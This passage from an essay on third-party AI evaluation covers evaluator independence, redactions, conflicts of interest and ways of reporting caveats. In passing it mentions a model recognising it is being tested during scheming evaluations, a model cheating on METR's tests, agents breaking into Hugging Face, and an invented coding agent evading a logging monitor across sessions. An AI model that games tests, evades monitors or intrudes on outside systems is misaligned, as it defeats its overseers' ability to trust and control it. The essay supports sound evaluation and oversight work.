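The redactions leave readers with less information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that they limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR acknowledging that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. He adds that the missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Someone who doubts that the acceleration will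 continue would want to read that analysis first.

The published account kept the conclusion but left out much of the evidence for it, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic let METR publish its criticism of the August risk report, so the omissions don't suggest that Anthropic was trying to make itself look good.

Anthropic has agreed to narrower redactions for the METR staff who now work inside the company, an arrangement McCandlish described as separate from the November study. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, these redactions cover areas including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. A fixed list makes excessive redactions easier to challenge, though people can still disagree about what counts as architecture, for example.

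According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic plans to sort outside evaluators into three tiers by their access and by whether they need permission to publish. It has approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face. If a system card called them all "independent evaluators" without further detail, readers would not know which ones could publish a finding without Anthropic's consent.

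### The open letter and AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that every developer should accept. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter dated September 18. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Its conditions include:

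- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose potential conflicts of interest.
- Companies allow the release of findings and evidence after a redaction process with a time limit. They may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
- Evaluators can communicate promptly and without a filter with the company's board and other privileged oversight bodies.
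- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Protection includes limits on retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after bad news.

A time limit on review stops a company from delaying a report indefinitely. When publication would be dangerous, evaluators with access to the board can still show directors the evidence behind a redacted conclusion. The officials who approved Challenger's last flight lacked that kind of information about the rocket joint.

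The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, who may tell the public where they disagree with one another or with company employees. If two evaluators interpret the same evidence differently, their disagreement qualifies the findings, and a single agreed summary would hide it.

Apollo's pilot partly meets these conditions. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and describe the effect of redactions. But the signatories want candid, direct conversations with relevant staff, and OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to. The signatories also want as much access as highly privileged employees have. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

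The Forum's letter cites AEF-1, the voluntary standard that also recommends minimum testing times, as an example of terms that companies and evaluators could make more common. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The letter lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce has used the standard in an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR in its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio in its published principles.

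AEF-1 asks evaluators to confirm that the developer had no organisational or financial control over them, and to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, none of the four companies redacted additional information important to the report's conclusions. METR's summary of the OpenAI monitoring pilot had to leave open whether important information had been redacted.

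Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist's employment question covers only current jobs. In METR's November study of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. His recent job does not appear in that report's checklist.

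Medical and scientific journals usually ask about past interests as well. *PNAS* treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. In AEF-1, someone who left the developer last month and someone who never worked there currently both answer "No". A similar question about the past would let readers tell them apart.

An assessor can also have financial ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four outside assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment on that basis. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

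*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to one another, to the industry and to a few philanthropic funders. These ties give readers a reason to want fuller disclosure, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

No developer has to accept the Forum's terms. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, and his fellow signatories therefore want companies and lawmakers to standardise and enforce such conditions.

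### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal records about the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

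OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and declined to discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

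Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned remaining employees that those who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

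Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. A company that opens its records to evaluators needs rules about what its staff may pass on, and the three may have broken them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI never told its main contact with METR which communication had broken the rules. His colleagues would then find it hard to know what they could safely discuss.

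Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to outside assessors, and on November 16 it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations.

In its letter, the Forum asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, but it doesn't ask them to protect employees who speak to evaluators. An engineer who is unsure whether a detail is confidential may decide not to mention it. Evaluators can report a redaction or a refused attestation, but they can't warn readers about a detail they were never told.

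## Ways of reporting that keep the qualifications

An evaluator can't report information it wasn't given, but it can state exactly what it examined and how much the evidence supports. AI evaluators and older professions have developed several ways of doing this. Some help a decision-maker more than others, and researchers have tested only a few.

### Declining to give a verdict

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Apollo Research tested early versions of it for misaligned behaviour such as scheming. According to the model's system card, Apollo's preliminary tests found nothing egregious, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. The system card told readers not to treat the testing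 as evidence about the model's alignment either way.

An example with invented numbers shows why a clean record was such weak evidence. Suppose one model in ten is a schemer, and a well-behaved model passes the tests 99% of the time. If schemers can't recognise a test and pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of scheming from 10% to about 2%. If they can recognise it and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.6%, although "no misbehaviour found" would be true in both cases.

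Apollo Research's decision resembles a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion, and it fits the organisation's published norms, which rule out work that would misrepresent its results. But a disclaimer usually causes trouble for the audited company, while Anthropic could release its model anyway. A hurried reader might also remember "nothing egregious" and forget the rest.

A refusal to give a verdict is more useful if the evaluator explains what evidence would allow one, because the developer then knows what to provide to get a verdict next time. For scheming, Apollo Research wants outsiders to review both the finished model and the training run, including the rewards used and how the developer responded to warning signs.

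### Testing claims one at a time

Evaluators can often answer part of a question firmly even when they can't answer all of it. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess specific claims about specific models and periods. An evaluator working this way can mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

For example, a developer might argue that its coding agent is safe to use internally because a monitor sees every action, the monitor catches nearly all sabotage, staff respond to alarms within an hour, and the agent cannot reach outside systems. If the argument needs all four claims, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, there is only a 66% chance that the whole argument holds. Calling it "largely supported" would therefore be misleading, even though the phrase describes the individual claims fairly. Reporting a separate answer for each claim also shows the developer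 which part to fix.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, apply the same discipline to the evaluations themselves. They want regulation to require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind a test, such as that the developer has considered all the important threats, that the test tasks adequately represent the real danger, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified. A report that listed them would therefore have some uncomfortable gaps, but readers would know where its conclusion was weakest.

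In 2025, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or systems. METR read the unredacted report, questioned Anthropic in writing, interviewed employees and asked for specific assurances about the models covered. Anthropic also told METR privately how much it had increased effective computing power between models, because the argument depended partly on the new model being similar to earlier ones. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

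METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A review limited to a final verdict might not have uncovered it.

METR reached a conclusion favourable to Anthropic but qualified it. METR had assumed that Anthropic answered many questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It also distinguished this review from an assessment in which the outside evaluator builds its own case for or against the risk. A reader could therefore accept METR's judgement of Anthropic's argument without taking it as proof that nobody had concealed anything.

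The main weakness of testing claims is that the developer usually writes them. An evaluator may confirm ten claims about a monitor and never ask whether employees can switch it off. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that evaluation on developers' terms reinforces a narrow, developer-centred idea of what evaluation is for. After the sabotage review, METR said that outsiders should also make their own assessments, starting from different threats. An evaluator could at least list the important claims the developer did not make.

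### AI Assurance Levels

In its remark about gaming, METR tells readers what its review could not have detected. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to include this information in a standard form. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

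Suppose 5% of developers are hiding a serious fault. If an audit that catches only 10% of such faults finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault is still 4.5%. If the audit catches 90%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Readers can therefore use a level to see which audit was more thorough, but not how much a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden fault.

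The levels could also become misleading badges. A developer that failed a demanding AAL-2 audit may be no more dangerous than one that passed at AAL-1, because the AAL-1 auditor might not have looked where the problem was. "Audited to AAL-2" describes only the examination, so an evaluator needs to state the level and the result in the same sentence.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For instance, an auditor might find that a company adequately controls a coding agent as long as the agent has no access to email. That finding would expire as soon as the company gave the agent an email account.

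This works only if somebody notices the change. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving areas such as governance, extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Expiry also gives the client a reason to argue for loose conditions. A favourable finding would last far longer under "no major change to the agent's tools" than under "no access to email", and the two sides might disagree about whether the finding had lapsed.

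### Likelihood and confidence

An evaluator may think an event is unlikely but have little evidence for it. If it reports only "low risk", the reader can't tell whether that judgement is based on many good tests or almost none.

American intelligence agencies have a rule for keeping the two apart. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US government's standard for intelligence analysis, gives analysts a scale of words for likelihood:

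| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately from the likelihood of the event, and base that confidence on things like the quality of their sources. The directive forbids them to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, because a reader could easily take "high confidence" to mean "high probability".

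An evaluator's confidence in an estimate matters to someone deciding whether to act now or test further. Two evaluators might each put the probability of a serious failure at 20%. One has long experience with similar systems, and another month of testing would barely change the figure. The other has a single ambiguous result and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 2% or 38%. More testing could be very valuable in the second case, because either answer might change which precautions are justified.

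The experiments on uncertain advice suggest that evaluators lose little credibility by giving numerical ranges, though they did not test separate statements of likelihood and confidence. An evaluator that adopts the scale should print the percentages beside the words, because otherwise one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%.

An evaluator with no sound basis for choosing between 1% and 30% should give that whole range or decline to give a probability, because a phrase from an official scale would make a guess look like a measurement.

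### Guidance from the international network

The European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the US, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It tells them to decide before testing why they are running a test, precisely what it measures and what it leaves out. An evaluator that has said its test measures "answering graduate-level science questions" will find it harder to claim later that it measured scientific ability in general.

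NAAIMES also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it excludes the interpretation of results, and tests of AI agents, safeguards and models' tendencies to misbehave. Most disputes over thresholds are about these matters.

Canada's AI Safety Institute covered interpretation in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post for the network published by ISED, the country's innovation ministry. The institute proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also says almost every evaluation should include a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs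 from 74% to 89%. A rival that answers 87 correctly has an interval of about 79% to 92%, so the scores alone are weak evidence that it is better.

Such an interval does not account for poorly chosen questions or weak elicitation, so the evaluator still has to describe those limits in words.

Evaluators also have to describe exactly what they tested and how. NTI (2026), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biological evaluations that treats a result as the performance of one specified system under one specified procedure. The system includes the model and its prompts, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the scoring, the evaluator's access and the effort the evaluator could put into drawing out good performance. Changing any of these can change the result. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University,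 told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting systems, adds sources of variation at each step.

A full description would be too long for many readers. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need to know exactly how a safeguard failed. Before testing, an evaluator can also ask readers which results would change their decision, in line with the French advice summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If no plausible result would change a launch decision, the evaluator might use its few days to test another question.

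### Forms, cards and a consensus exercise

Standard forms can remind evaluators to include the context that qualifies their findings. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a form with six kinds of context: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, its methods, the auditor's access and resources, how the process was protected, and who reviewed it. Most of the existing reports it examined left out important items, such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

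*Evaluation Cards*, the large study of published results by Reuel and colleagues, found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. When a developer and an outsider had reported the same kind of result, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the fields needed to reproduce it, and developers filled in none. Reuel and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand, so their system gathers information automatically from published sources. Readers can trace a headline score to the test and scoring rule behind it. Policy readers and researchers get different views of the same record, which may keep the short version connected to the caveats, though the system cannot recover caveats that nobody published.

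Evaluators and their readers also have to agree on what belongs in a report. Evals-Consensus, an initiative on evaluation practice, used the Delphi method to seek agreement. In this method, experts answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and reconsider their own. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) says the organisers registered their procedure in advance and sought input from government, policy, academia, industry and working evaluators. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) says that by June the initiative had issued its first guidance, which recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations worldwide signed a public statement supporting it.

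Support from several professions makes the guidance easier to adopt, but it doesn't show that the practices lead to better decisions. Consensus can also hide important differences, since laboratories and regulators may both endorse "clear reporting" while laboratories want to protect trade secrets and regulators want a verdict they can enforce. Reuel and colleagues found in their interviews that the importance of particular details varied between types of reader. A Delphi study can preserve such differences if its organisers publish each group's answers alongside the combined result.

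### Fixing the rules before testing

An evaluator has more freedom to please a client after seeing the results. It can choose between scoring rules, drop an awkward task or argue about whether "inconclusive" sounds too harsh. Preregistration removes some of that freedom by recording a dated plan before testing begins.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering the model's details, exact prompts and settings before collecting data. Researchers may run pilot tests first, but should say where piloting ends. If they later notice an unexpected pattern, they should report it as exploratory and, where warranted, test it in a new registered study. The paper also encourages researchers to report results for many plausible combinations of models, prompts and settings. METR did something similar when it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under different scoring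 rules.

An evaluator who tries several versions of a test and reports only one can seriously mislead readers. If 11 independent versions each have a 5% chance of producing a spurious result, there is a 43% chance that at least one will. Real versions of a test resemble one another, so the true figure would usually be lower, but the risk of misleading readers remains.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an unusually strict form of preregistration. Its authors tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, the configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the thresholds they would apply. They then ran the same analysis on six models released after that date, so they could not have adjusted the plan to suit those models' results. An outside evaluator could do much the same by registering its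 plan before the developer grants access to a new model.

The plan should include the wording of the conclusion. An evaluator comparing a measurement with a threshold might commit to these sentences:

| Result | Wording agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below the threshold | "The result is below the threshold under the conditions tested." |
| The whole interval is above the threshold | "The result is above the threshold under the conditions tested." |
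| The interval includes the threshold | "The test does not settle whether the model crosses the threshold. The following tests might." |
| The measurement is unreliable | "We draw no conclusion about the threshold, for the following reason." |

A client that accepts this table beforehand can hardly complain later that "does not settle" is unexpected, and the evaluator avoids negotiating the wording a few days before a launch. The last row covers cases like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating made METR distrust all its own estimates.

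An evaluator shouldn't ignore a serious discovery because it didn't preregister a test for it. It can depart from the plan and say where it did. Preregistration still leaves the developer free to choose the evaluator and limit its access, so it protects the analysis much better than the choice of questions.

### Second readers and recorded dissent

Like the forensic experts in the study by Murrie and colleagues, an evaluator's staff may not notice their own bias toward a client. Someone who has no contact with the client and no responsibility for winning its next contract can read the evidence and the draft conclusion.

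In financial auditing, PCAOB rules already require a second qualified auditor to review the main judgements and approve the report before the firm releases it. Someone who led either of the company's last two audits normally can't take that role. The reviewer still isn't fully independent, because they work for the audit firm or are an outsider it hired, and the firm wants to keep the client. An AI evaluator with only ten employees might exchange reviewers with another organisation, if the developer's confidentiality terms allow it.

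Reviewers need a specific task to protect caveats. One useful task is to read only the evidence, write a conclusion, and then compare it with the draft's. If the draft's conclusion is firmer, its writer has to find the missing support or restore the qualification. The client can still correct factual mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to do so without letting them influence the conclusions.

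Reviewers and evaluators will sometimes still disagree, and in its open letter the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators be free to share these disagreements. A report might state that four evaluators thought a safeguard was adequate and one did not, and give the reason in a sentence.

Recording a dissent doesn't guarantee that it will reach the public. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. It included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had dropped caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. As in the British dossier, the public text was more decisive and more favourable to the government's case. Evaluators can reduce this risk by putting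 a dissent in the summary as well as the full report.

### Do fuller reports help readers?

All these practices assume that readers will learn something from the added words. Changes to financial audit reports offer a test of that assumption. From 2013, auditors of Britain's main listed companies had to report, alongside their usual opinion, the biggest risks of misstatement they had considered, the size of error they treated as material, and the scope of their work.

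Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom*, found no significant effect on audit fees, audit quality or investors' reactions to the reports. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson later suggested that investors didn't react because they already knew about most of the risks from other sources.

Other research is more encouraging. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) also studied the British change and concluded that companies' financial reporting improved without a detectable rise in audit costs. In the United States, auditors of large companies began describing "critical audit matters" in 2019, which are material issues that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) found that companies changed the notes in their accounts that these descriptions referred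 to. Companies may be more careful about a subject once they know the auditor will write about it publicly.

None of these studies measured the pull toward favourable answers or toward decisive ones. The auditors still gave the same kind of overall opinion, and the researchers examined whether the extra text had any effect, so the results don't show whether a fuller report makes an evaluator more honest about its conclusion.

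They suggest that length has little value when it repeats what readers know. Readers of AI evaluations often know much less than investors do, because developers keep so much of the evidence private. A statement that the evaluator had four days, or never saw the final model, may be new to everyone who relies on the report. But a stock price combines the judgements of many professional readers, while a hospital manager may never open the full report. The few qualifications that could change a decision therefore need to be at the top.

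### Caveats that protect only the evaluator

Some evaluators may respond to demands for more caveats by attaching the same ones to every report. "Results may not generalise" is nearly always true. If it appears in all of them, a reader can't use it to tell a strong test from a weak one.

Evaluators can give readers far more information by warning about some reports than by warning about all of them. Suppose 10 of 100 reports rest on seriously inadequate tests. If evaluators put a warning on all 100, a reader still knows only that any given report has a 10% chance of being inadequate. If they instead attach a specific warning to 15 reports and catch nine of the ten bad ones, a report with a warning has a 60% chance of resting on a bad test, and a report without one has about a 1% chance.

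Evaluators have a reason to prefer useless warnings. If a model later causes harm, the evaluator can point to its warning that testing has limits. If the warning was too cautious, probably nobody will find out. Clients may not object, since a vague caveat that appears in every report doesn't single out their product.

Since 1995, American securities law has protected companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided that they include "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the outcome. Courts have refused this protection to companies that offer only boilerplate warnings. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. Lawmakers could make specific caveats part of that practice, so that an evaluator would gain protection by naming the test it didn't run rather than by warning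 that AI is unpredictable.

A caveat is useful when the evaluator states what was missing and which way it could change the answer. For example, an evaluator might write, "We had no access to the version without filters, so the model may be more capable than our results suggest." The developer also learns from this what to provide. If the missing evidence could change the answer in either direction, the evaluator can say so.

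An evaluator can check each caveat in a draft by asking whether any reader would act differently without it. If not, the caveat should probably move to the methods section or be cut. This check can go wrong when the evaluator doesn't know its readers well, which is another reason to ask them what they are deciding before testing begins.

### One finding written three ways

In this invented case, a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of its coding agent's attempts to switch off logging. An evaluator spends eight working days staging 60 attempts. The monitor catches all 48 that the agent completes in one session, but only nine of the 12 that it spreads over several sessions. The evaluator had planned to report these two groups separately.

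An overstated report could say:

> The monitor catches 95% of attempts to switch off logging and meets the developer's standard.

This version is decisive and favourable, and its arithmetic is correct, because 57 of 60 is 95%. But the overall interval runs from 86% to 98%, so the test doesn't establish that the monitor meets the standard. The average also depends on how many attempts of each type the evaluator chose to include. With 30 of each type and the same detection rates, the average would have been about 88%.

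The evaluator could protect itself instead:

> The monitor performed well in many of the scenarios examined. However, the results may not generalise, and no testing can rule out failures. Readers should be cautious.

Every sentence is defensible, but the developer could print the same text about almost any monitor. A manager deciding whether to let the agent work across several sessions would learn nothing from it about the weakness the test found.

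A qualified report can be more useful than either:

> We tested the claim that the monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to switch off logging. It caught 48 of 48 single-session attempts (95% interval: 93% to 100%) and nine of 12 multi-session attempts (47% to 91%). The single-session results are consistent with the claim but do not prove it. It is very likely (80–95%) that the monitor misses more than one in 20 multi-session attempts. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because we staged only 12 such attempts and designed them ourselves. We did not test an agent that knows how the monitor works, which might evade it more often. We advise against relying on this monitor for multi-session work until the developer has improved it. If it then caught all of 60 new multi-session attempts, that would support the 95% claim for attempts of this kind. These findings no longer apply if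 the developer changes the agent, its tools or the monitor.

The manager can act on this today by restricting the agent to single sessions or by accepting a risk whose source is clear. The developer knows what to fix and what result would count as a successful retest. If the system card has room for only one line, the evaluator can write: "Caught 48 of 48 single-session attempts but only 9 of 12 multi-session attempts; very likely falls short of the 95% claim for multi-session work."
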